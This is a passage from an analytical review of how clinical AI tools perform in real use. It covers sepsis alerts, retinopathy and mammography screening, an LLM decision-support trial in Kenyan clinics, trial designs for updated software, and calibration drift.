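The nurses also saw benefits that accuracy tests would not measure. They hoped to improve their own reading of photographs by comparing it with the system's. Several said that doctors dismissed their assessments, and these nurses wanted to use the system's results to show that they had been right. When the system worked, a nurse could refer a patient the same day instead of waiting for an email.

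Poor accuracy was not the main problem. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The study overlapped with the fieldwork or followed soon after it. For sight-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity was 91%, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both. Yet the programme referred 2,412 patients, nearly a third, because of eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. The study had no comparison group of clinics without the system, so it cannot show whether the system helped more patients keep their sight.

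Google has since announced a plan for about a million AI screenings in Thailand over ten years, or about 100,000 a year. The company now estimates that 6 million people in the country have diabetes.

### COMPOSER in San Diego

COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates an emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If a patient's data are too unlike the data it was trained on, COMPOSER marks the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score, which reduces false alarms. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, an alert appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately.

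UC San Diego switched the alert on in both of its emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before that date with 1,152 from the five months after.

| | Before | Forecast without the alert | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
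| Received every recommended treatment step | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received enough fluid on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The forecasts come from a Bayesian structural time-series model. It treats each month's death rate before the launch as the sum of a trend, the effects of factors such as season, patient numbers, age and severity of illness, and random noise. The researchers extended this pattern over the next five months and took the difference between the actual rate and the forecast as the effect of the alert. That difference has two parts:

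9.5 − 11.4 = (9.5 − 10.3) + (10.3 − 11.4) = −0.8 − 1.1 = −1.9 percentage points.

More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, since the alert's first five months ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the forecast was based on only 23 monthly figures, which cover one full winter and part of another, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. The observed drop of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, because chance alone typically shifts the difference between groups of this size by about one point.

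Boussina and colleagues calculate that 22 more patients survived than expected. Their margin of error, 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, corresponds to about 3 to 40 patients. The number of alerts suggests that even 22 is too high. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 in all, and in earlier tests about 20% of its alerts were correct. At that rate, about 225 alerts were for patients who had sepsis. If 11.4% of those patients would otherwise have died, the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those 26 deaths to save 22 people. The benefit could have been larger than this calculation implies, because the flagged patients may have been sicker than average, more alerts may have been correct in live use, and, as the researchers suggest, the alert may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. Even so, it probably saved fewer than 22 patients.

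As in the before-and-after study of Epic's model, the death rate could have fallen because doctors recognised more mild cases. The number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. But winter infections could explain the increase, and the patients' severity scores and other illnesses were similar in the two periods, so better recognition of mild cases remains only a possibility.

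The evidence that treatment improved is stronger. The share of patients who received every recommended step rose by five percentage points, and the forecast for that measure was close to the earlier figure. Treatment improved at both hospitals, but deaths fell significantly only at the "safety net" hospital, which mainly serves people with little access to care elsewhere. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other hospital, which takes the most complex cases, had other illnesses that prompt treatment could not overcome. The difference could also be due to chance, since only about 109 patients died at the two hospitals together after the launch. A significant result at only one hospital does not establish that the alert's effects differed. The study also did not examine patients who triggered an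 alert but never had sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

Boussina and colleagues point to the nurses' answers as a possible reason for the lower death rate. When a nurse chose to notify a doctor, the patient received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner, after adjustment, than when a nurse closed the chart without answering. But patients also received antibiotics about 19 hours sooner when the nurse answered that treatment or tests were already under way, and in those cases the doctor probably learned nothing new from the alert. More likely, the nurses' answers reflected how ill the patients looked, and doctors treat patients who look very ill sooner with or without an alert.

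### TREWS and the alerts that waited

The same difficulty affects the best-known study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. Adams and colleagues published the five-site study in 2022. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports the study's main result, that mortality among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time.

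TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, so the study compared prompt responses to alerts with late ones, not care with TREWS and care without it. Clinicians decided which alerts to answer first, and whatever influenced that decision might also have affected who survived, which would confound the comparison. Freethink gives the example of an overwhelmed team, which may answer alerts late and also give worse care in other ways.

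A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the alert does nothing and that 1,000 flagged patients are split equally between quiet and busy shifts. Staff answer 80% of alerts promptly on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. Regardless of how quickly staff answer, 10% of patients die on quiet shifts and 16% on busy ones.

| | Answered promptly | Answered late |
|---|---|---|
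| Patients on quiet shifts | 400 (40 died) | 100 (10 died) |
| Patients on busy shifts | 200 (32 died) | 300 (48 died) |
| Overall mortality | 12.0% | 14.5% |

Mortality is 17% lower among the patients whose alerts got a prompt answer, even though the alert saved nobody.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many such factors as they could. If hospitals recorded how busy each shift was, researchers could compare patients within quiet shifts and within busy ones, and the difference in this example would disappear. But hospitals seldom record how worried a doctor was or how overstretched a team was on a particular night. Bias could also make prompt answers appear less useful than they are, if doctors hurry to the patients who look worst.

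Even if prompt treatment did save lives, TREWS may not account for all of the benefit, because a doctor who responds quickly to an alert may already suspect sepsis. A comparison with the period before TREWS may not show how patients fare without any alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of 20 clinicians at a 285-bed hospital, notes that TREWS replaced an older alert there based on simple rules.

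*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes the TREWS study as a trial, but nobody assigned patients to prompt or late responses to the alert, so the result is an association. The article also credits much of the system's success to the clinicians who helped design it. They may well have made the alert easier to use, but the article acknowledges that TREWS differs from less successful systems in several other ways.

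### Why results can improve anyway

Before-and-after studies with no separate comparison group are common in research on sepsis alerts. An AHRQ review of sepsis prediction and recognition programmes, covering work published between January 2018 and August 2023, found 36 of them, in addition to eight primary studies that qualified for full review.

One reason to distrust such studies is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If a hospital has 240 sepsis patients a month and a steady underlying death rate of 10%, its monthly rate will vary by about two percentage points by chance. If it introduces an alert after a month in which 14% died, the rate will probably fall the next month whether or not the alert works. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the San Diego result, because the researchers used 23 months of earlier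 data and the hospital had begun exploring the project two to three years before launch.

Secular trends are a greater concern in the San Diego study. These are changes over time that would have happened without the model, such as the end of a pandemic or the arrival of better-trained staff. The forecast accounts for a trend only if it continues much as before. The health system launched the alert in both emergency departments at once, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison data from the same period. Launching it in one department a few months before the other would have allowed such a comparison. They report no other quality improvement projects during those months, but the launch itself included teaching sessions and regular feedback for nurses. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching.

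Hospitals and journals may also be more willing to publish successes. In a simple comparison of groups the size of San Diego's, the death rate has to fall by about 1.9 percentage points to reach statistical significance. If 40 such hospitals tried a useless alert, about one would see a fall that large by chance. If the other 39 published nothing, the only published study would show a large benefit. Selective publication also exaggerates real benefits. An alert that lowers the death rate by half a point would reach significance in a study of this size only if chance made the benefit look almost four times as large.

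The published results are consistent. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert, close to the reductions of 17% for COMPOSER and 18.7% for TREWS. Pooling evens out chance differences between studies but cannot remove a bias that many of them share. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) therefore treat tracking patients' outcomes after deployment as a way to notice that a benefit may be fading, not as evidence that the model caused the benefit.

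### Ordinary operation in 2025 and 2026

More recent reports describe systems in daily use. PACS-AI is open-source software that fetches scans from a hospital's image archive, runs models on them and displays the results in a viewer doctors already know. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the platform's developers, reports that PACS-AI is installed at six Canadian hospitals. Four of these mainly use it to analyse old scans, and all the usage figures come from the Montreal Heart Institute.

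Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, three heart models at the institute processed 413 angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries. More than one model could run on each angiogram, so there were 607 jobs in total. Of these, 92 (15%) failed, all because the angiogram contained no images of the type the model needed. The software displays a reason whenever a model does not run, so a doctor can tell a missing result from a normal one.

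Clinicians consulted the results in about 110 procedures a month, up from 50 six months earlier. The models were processing about 260 angiograms a month by the summer, so clinicians probably left most results unopened.

Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated about 15% of the reports that the software returned, and 78% of their 638 ratings were positive. That percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because clinicians were more likely to review cases that the software had flagged or that they disagreed with. The 140 negative ratings are more informative. In 41 of them, the clinician thought the model had missed an important finding, and in 33 the clinician disagreed with a measurement. Another 57 were about confusing text, the wrong images, the wrong side of the body, or delays.

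The team also found that a model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, the software library it runs on. They now send ten test cases with each model, and every hospital must reproduce the original predictions before using the model. An audit of models waiting for release found missing files and one model whose label named the wrong type of scan.

Cook and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in another imaging deployment, according to El Arab and colleagues. Performance varied with image characteristics, the system's technical design and changes in how the hospital routed scans to the software. Technical failures created extra work for staff. The hospital responded by changing its routing rules, fixing faults and, in some cases, replacing a model.

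El Arab and colleagues also describe a study by Rohren and colleagues (2025), in which the number of false positives depended partly on the scanner's manufacturer and on artefacts, which are marks on an image that do not come from the patient's body. The study recorded one probable case of automation bias, in which a clinician seems to have accepted a wrong result that their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to reject. Such findings can usually be no more than probable, because nobody knows what the clinician would have concluded without the software.

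Automation bias is also easy to miss. Rohren and colleagues relied partly on radiologists' reports to monitor the software. If a radiologist copies the software's mistake into the report, the two match and the software appears to have been correct. Finding the mistake requires a second expert to read the scan without seeing the software's output or the first report, and few hospitals could afford that for every patient. One recorded case is therefore weak evidence of how often automation bias occurs.

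Some projects run into difficulty before clinicians see the system. El Arab and colleagues report that, in the English health service, Ramsay and colleagues (2025) found that shortages of staff and project managers, slow contracting, incompatible computer systems and trouble linking data delayed implementation. Local approval arrangements also differed, so a solution that worked at one hospital did not necessarily work at another.

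### Which failures could an earlier stage have caught?

The failures fall into four groups, and an earlier stage could have revealed many of them.

| Type of failure | Examples | Where it could have come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Data connection | Slow uploads in Thailand, unsuitable images in Montreal | Silent trial |
| Workflow | Rejected photographs that sent patients to another clinic | Silent trial for the number of rejections, visits to clinics for the consequences |
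| Alert burden | Too many false positives, some linked to the type of scanner | External validation and silent trial |
| Human response | Unanswered alerts, automation bias | Partly in tests with clinicians, otherwise only in use |

Data faults are the easiest to catch early. Running the system in the Thai clinics for a week with its predictions hidden would have shown that uploads were slow and that the system was rejecting many photographs, but not that a rejection could make a patient miss a day's work. Finding that out required asking the nurses what would happen after a rejection, which someone could have done before the system was installed.

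A silent trial can count alerts but cannot establish how many staff will tolerate. San Diego's nurses each received fewer than two COMPOSER alerts a month and left only 5.9% unanswered, a share that stayed steady for five months. At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The number of alerts, their accuracy, and San Diego's work with its nurses before launch probably each explain part of this difference. During its silent trial, San Diego also had doctors review the hidden alerts as they occurred and adjusted the system in response, so the trial tested whether alerts were useful as well as correct.

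Researchers can study some of the ways clinicians respond to software before deployment by giving them the same cases with and without it. In one such test of a Montreal model that assesses the right side of the heart, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72% to 78% and medical students' from 44% to 64%. The students gained most, but they are the least able to recognise a wrong answer. Researchers could measure how often each group accepts wrong outputs by deliberately including some in the test. The result would probably still underestimate how often this happens in practice, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct results on a busy ward may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who knows researchers are watching.

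## Randomised trials of AI-assisted care

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, clinicians or hospitals get the software, so any differences between the groups in how ill the patients are or how busy the staff are, recorded or not, are due to luck. The before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts lack this protection against systematic differences. Trials have shown that AI can help doctors find more disease and take over some of their work, but there is much less evidence that it makes patients healthier.

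### From a correct output to a healthier patient

A correct output helps a patient only if it arrives in time, changes a decision and leads to an action that works, so improving how staff respond can do more good than improving the model. Suppose a model correctly warns of 100 complications. Seventy warnings come early enough, and 28 of those tell staff something new. Staff act on 14 of the 28, and treatment works a quarter of the time, so three or four complications are prevented. A more sensitive model that caught 110 complications would prevent less than half a complication more, at the same rates. Persuading staff to act on 21 of the original 28 warnings, rather than 14, would prevent nearly two more.

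Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that developers should work backwards from the outcome they want to improve. A model changes what clinicians do, so developers need to estimate the causal effect of that change on patients, which an AUROC does not measure.

One example is software that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors diagnose the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. Only patients who had both tests can supply training data. The same model, with the same AUROC, is a different intervention depending on which patients the hospital runs it on. If the hospital runs it only when a doctor has already ordered the scan, it may prevent some unnecessary scans, but it will not find patients whose disease nobody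 suspected. To find those patients, the hospital has to run the model on everyone with an ECG. The disease is less common in that group, so a larger share of positive results will be false than the model's original test suggested.

Because trials are expensive, Joshi and colleagues want developers to make more use of off-policy evaluation before running one. This method uses past records to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed the model. For example, if the model would recommend early antibiotics for a group of similar patients, and doctors gave them to one in four, the analyst counts each treated patient four times so that they stand in for the whole group. The estimate is wrong if doctors chose that quarter for reasons missing from the record, which is also the weakness of the TREWS study. Off-policy evaluation can help a team choose which model to test in a trial, but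 it is a poor substitute for the trial itself.

### Behind the 81% success rate

Plana, Shung and colleagues counted 41 randomised trials of machine learning in a 2022 review. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 published between January 2018 and November 2023. The reviews used different inclusion criteria, but newer trials explain much of the gap, since 63 of the 86 appeared after the start of 2021. Newer reviews cover narrower fields. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found 19 trials published up to November 2024, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a 2026 review, pools only cardiovascular trials.

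Of Han and colleagues' 86 trials, 65 reported a significant improvement in their main outcome, and five showed that AI was no worse than the alternative by more than a set margin. These 70 trials are the 81% with a favourable result.

| Main outcome | Trials | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Management of care | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
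| Clinicians' decisions | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Trials with diagnostic outcomes succeeded least often, though the difference could be chance, so the results don't suggest that trials succeed by choosing easy diagnostic outcomes. The more serious problem is that many of the other outcomes used to judge success are also intermediate, such as the time a diabetic patient's glucose stays within a target range, or the number of conversations doctors have with cancer patients about serious illness.

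The median trial had 359 patients, which gives the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 42% in the share of patients found to have a polyp. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% with the same chance would take about 6,400 patients, so small trials have little choice but to measure outcomes such as polyp detection.

Fifty-four of the trials (63%) were each run at a single centre, where an enthusiastic team may get more out of a tool than later buyers will. Thirty-seven trials were in gastroenterology, and four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of those.

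Unpublished trials are harder to allow for. Han and colleagues cite a review of 627 registered AI trials in which only nine were readily identifiable as published, although some of the rest were still running. Maru and colleagues found that 27 of 74 completed trials had results within three years, which is a better guide. If the 86 published trials were a similar share of all completed trials, about 150 others would be unpublished. If half of those succeeded, the overall success rate would be about 61%.

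### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested software for selecting which mammograms should get a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

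| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. The other figures are the trial's final results, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

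The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial set out to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer, about 82 with AI against 93 without, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

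The higher sensitivity also needs careful reading. It is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some cancers found at screening grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, and finding more of those also raises sensitivity. The software's group had roughly 74 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The position paper presents the extra cancers as reassuring because most were invasive, small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Small invasive tumours are worth finding early, but some of them would never have caused harm. If the software mostly found dangerous cancers sooner, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in that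 group.

MASAI is still the most convincing large success for clinical AI, mainly because it saved so much work. Radiologists did just over half the usual reading, and the trial found no sign that women were worse off. Countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram would not save this work, and it will take years to establish whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

### Correct outputs that changed little

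People with atrial fibrillation are more likely to have a stroke, and anticoagulant drugs lower that risk. A 2019 trial by Wang and colleagues, which Han and colleagues describe, tested an AI system that identified such patients at high risk. Doctors who had the system did not start more patients on anticoagulants, so it could not prevent strokes by increasing use of the drugs. The doctors may already have known who was at risk and had reasons not to treat them, such as a risk of bleeding or the patient's refusal, in which case a more accurate model would not have changed their decisions. In a cancer care trial, by contrast, predictions of death combined with nudges that prompted doctors to act led to more conversations about serious illness.

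Colonoscopy software does change what doctors do, leading them to find and remove more polyps. But a 2023 review of 21 trials, also cited by Han and colleagues, found no significant increase in the detection of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer. Of the 32 gastroenterology trials that measured time, 12 found that AI made procedures longer and only two found that it made them shorter.

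### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients, often without a doctor to consult. AI Consult reads their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

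Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The reversal probably arose because the two groups of officers were unevenly spread among the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline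 had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman tended to do worse regardless of which officer saw them, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. The adjustment is sensible, but the result is weak evidence of benefit because the effect appears only after adjustment and could still be zero.

The notes improved much more clearly. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high if the officer had AI Consult, and the same was true of the treatment plan. Some of this improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, since the tool comments on the notes and the reviewers graded the notes. Among measures closer to treatment, correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and the care of malnourished children did not differ significantly, and officers without the tool identified slightly more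 people at risk of diabetes. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, but the researchers added that analysis after the trial.

Reviewers rated the advice behind red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 outputs, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases, so officers probably left a lot of good advice unused.

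*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, had more promising results. It reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Penda actively encouraged staff to use the tool in that study, whereas the trial added no incentives. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 2024 and found that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes.

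A 14-day outcome can also miss a benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed the defect, the cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks anyway, and the visit would have counted as a success.

Treatment failure was also too rare for a trial of this size to detect a meaningful difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that doing so would take about 139,000 people. Even a very small benefit might be worth having from a tool that costs four cents per patient, but few funders will pay for a trial large enough to find it. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which outcome suits a general-purpose tool. Joshi and colleagues advise beginning with an outcome, but that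 advice is hard to follow for AI Consult because it comments on everything from rashes to malaria.

### 83% on simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

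This is strong evidence of diagnostic ability, because the system had to decide what to ask, which is much harder than choosing from a list of answers. But the physicians worked alone, whereas a doctor with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist. Also, nobody used the diagnoses to treat patients.

The effect on patients would depend on how often missed diagnoses harm them. In the Kenyan clinics, about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without AI, so perfect diagnosis could have prevented failure in at most about two patients in a hundred. A clinic for people with unexplained illnesses would offer far more room for improvement.

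Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Like a silent trial, this study can test accuracy on real patients but cannot show whether they recover sooner. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), a Harvard team whose language model also outperformed physicians rightly concluded that such systems are ready for prospective trials.

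### Is a trial of last year's software any use?

OpenAI had released newer models than GPT-4o well before the Kenyan results appeared. Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials suit clinical AI badly because they usually take a year or more, and by the end the model may be out of date. Patients, workflows and definitions of disease may also change in the meantime. Fosset and colleagues cite the Epic sepsis model as an example of a tool that declined over time, but the Michigan study they rely on covered a single period of less than a year and showed only that the model performed poorly during it.

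Some trials are slow because of the outcome they measure rather than their design. MASAI had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear, while the Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in under three months. A trial's result can also remain useful after the software is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before. Since radiologists would use both versions in the same way, it is reasonable to expect version 2.1 to do at least as well in practice. The same reasoning would be riskier for a language model, because a new version may word its advice differently or interrupt more often, and clinicians may respond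 differently.

Repeating a trial for each update is impractical. If an alert had cut deaths from 10% to 8%, and an update would cut them to 7.5%, a trial would need about 45,000 patients in each group to detect the improvement. Fosset and colleagues still want randomised trials, but ones that can accommodate change, and several designs can do so to some degree.

A cluster trial randomises clinicians, wards or hospitals instead of patients. The Kenyan researchers chose this design because an officer who had seen the tool's advice for one patient could not forget it for the next. The cost is statistical. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. With *m* patients per cluster and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

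1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With about 91 patients per officer, a correlation of only 0.01 between the outcomes of the same officer's patients gives a design effect of 1.9. The trial's 9,347 analysed patients would then provide about as much information as 4,900 patients randomised individually.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the software, starting at a randomly assigned time. This design suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce the software.

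| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | Usual care | AI | AI | AI |
| Ward B | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI |
| Ward C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI |

If winter infections raise the death rate in month 3, they also raise it in ward C, which does not yet have the software, so researchers can separate the effect of the season from that of the software. An update in month 3 would be a problem, however, because researchers could compare the new version only with ward C, and only for a month.

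A platform trial handles AI updates more directly because its single long-term protocol lets researchers add a new version as another group and drop an old one. Versions tested at the same time can share a comparison group, so testing two versions for a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% would take about 9,600 patients instead of the 12,800 needed for two separate trials. Repeated looks at the data raise the risk of a false positive, so researchers have to set the stopping rules in advance.

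Joshi and colleagues doubt that even adaptive trials of this kind will keep pace with AI. They suggest considering micro-randomisation, in which software randomly shows or withholds its output each time an occasion arises. A hospital could run this indefinitely to learn whether its alerts still help. But it would also withhold some alerts that might be correct, which is hard to defend once good evidence shows that the alerts save lives.

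Researchers can also randomise hospitals to either no tool or a tool that its maker updates under agreed rules. Such a trial would be more directly relevant to buyers, since hospitals usually buy software together with its updates, but it would not show which version worked best. Dynamic deployment, a proposal for language models, goes further by treating continuous change as part of the system under test.

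### When monitoring is enough

Fosset and colleagues would require a trial before deployment for new or high-risk models. They would let low-risk models go straight from a test in the workflow to monitoring if they have passed external validation and perform stably. After deployment, monitoring would continue if calibration slips within agreed limits and patients' outcomes hold steady. If performance falls in a way that might harm patients, the hospital would run a new trial, perhaps a stepped-wedge one, to check both the repaired model and its effect on patients. After a major failure or a change in the definition of the disease, the hospital would switch the model off until a full trial shows that it works.

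These rules are sensible, but "low-risk" needs a clearer definition, because the risk depends on how staff use the output as well as on the model. With the MASAI software, only one radiologist read most mammograms, so nobody else would catch what that radiologist missed, and a trial was essential. AI Consult's risk was that busy clinicians would accept bad advice, which no test on stored notes could measure. Monitoring should be enough for a forecast of how many intensive care beds a hospital will need, because staff can compare it with the true number the next day and a wrong forecast seldom harms anyone directly.

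A randomised trial may be the wrong tool when accuracy is the only open question. Han and colleagues point out that radiologists can read the same images with and without software, so there are no differences between patients to account for. This is not possible in colonoscopy because doctors remove the polyps they find.

Updates call for the same judgement. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose calibration worsens in patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group, recalibrates the model and runs it silently for seven days before switching the alerts back on. Such a small correction should not need a trial, but seven days is too short for the silent test. San Diego's two emergency departments together saw about 55 patients with sepsis a week. At that rate, a test would take nearly two weeks to reach the usual minimum of 100 events if it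 included all ages, and longer if it included only older patients.

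## Monitoring records: how performance changes after deployment

A hospital can recalibrate a sepsis model only if someone notices that its predictions have gone wrong. A locked model, whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use, can get worse because the hospital around it changes. Researchers who have followed models for years often find that predicted risks drift away from observed risks while the AUROC barely changes. Few of them followed software that clinicians were using, so there is much better evidence about how models decay than about how often they do.

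### What can change

Drift can start with a change in a model's inputs. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Toronto hospital where doctors began ordering fewer D-dimer and BNP tests, which help to diagnose blood clots and heart failure. A model that relies on those results then has less information about the same kind of patient.

The outcome can also become rarer or more common. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, where the share of patients who developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012.

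Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome can change, so that patients with the same inputs have a different risk than before. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, heart surgery patients in Great Britain and Ireland became older, and more of them had had a recent heart attack. The model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. By the end, EuroSCORE predicted 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred. Its AUROC showed no steady decline.

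These changes often happen together, as they did in heart surgery. Separating them still helps, because a hospital can see a change in the inputs the same day but must wait until outcomes are known to detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

### Why calibration can decay while the AUROC holds

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it misses a change that affects everyone's risk alike. Suppose the fall in kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2% cut every patient's odds by about a fifth. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% under an old model would then have a true risk of about 8%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have a true risk of about 25%. The AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital that treats patients at a predicted risk of 10% or more would now treat some whose true risk is below 10%.

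In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to VA hospitals and tested each on the next nine years of admissions. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models overpredicted the risk of kidney injury. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was strongly linked to a fall in the rate of kidney injury. The differences between types of model coincided with changes in how the inputs related to the outcome.

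The type of model is still a poor guide to how well its performance will hold up. In the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), which also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, Davis found that one kind of regression drifted about as little as the random forest. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024) reports that a neural network lost a clinically significant amount of net benefit in British heart surgery data.

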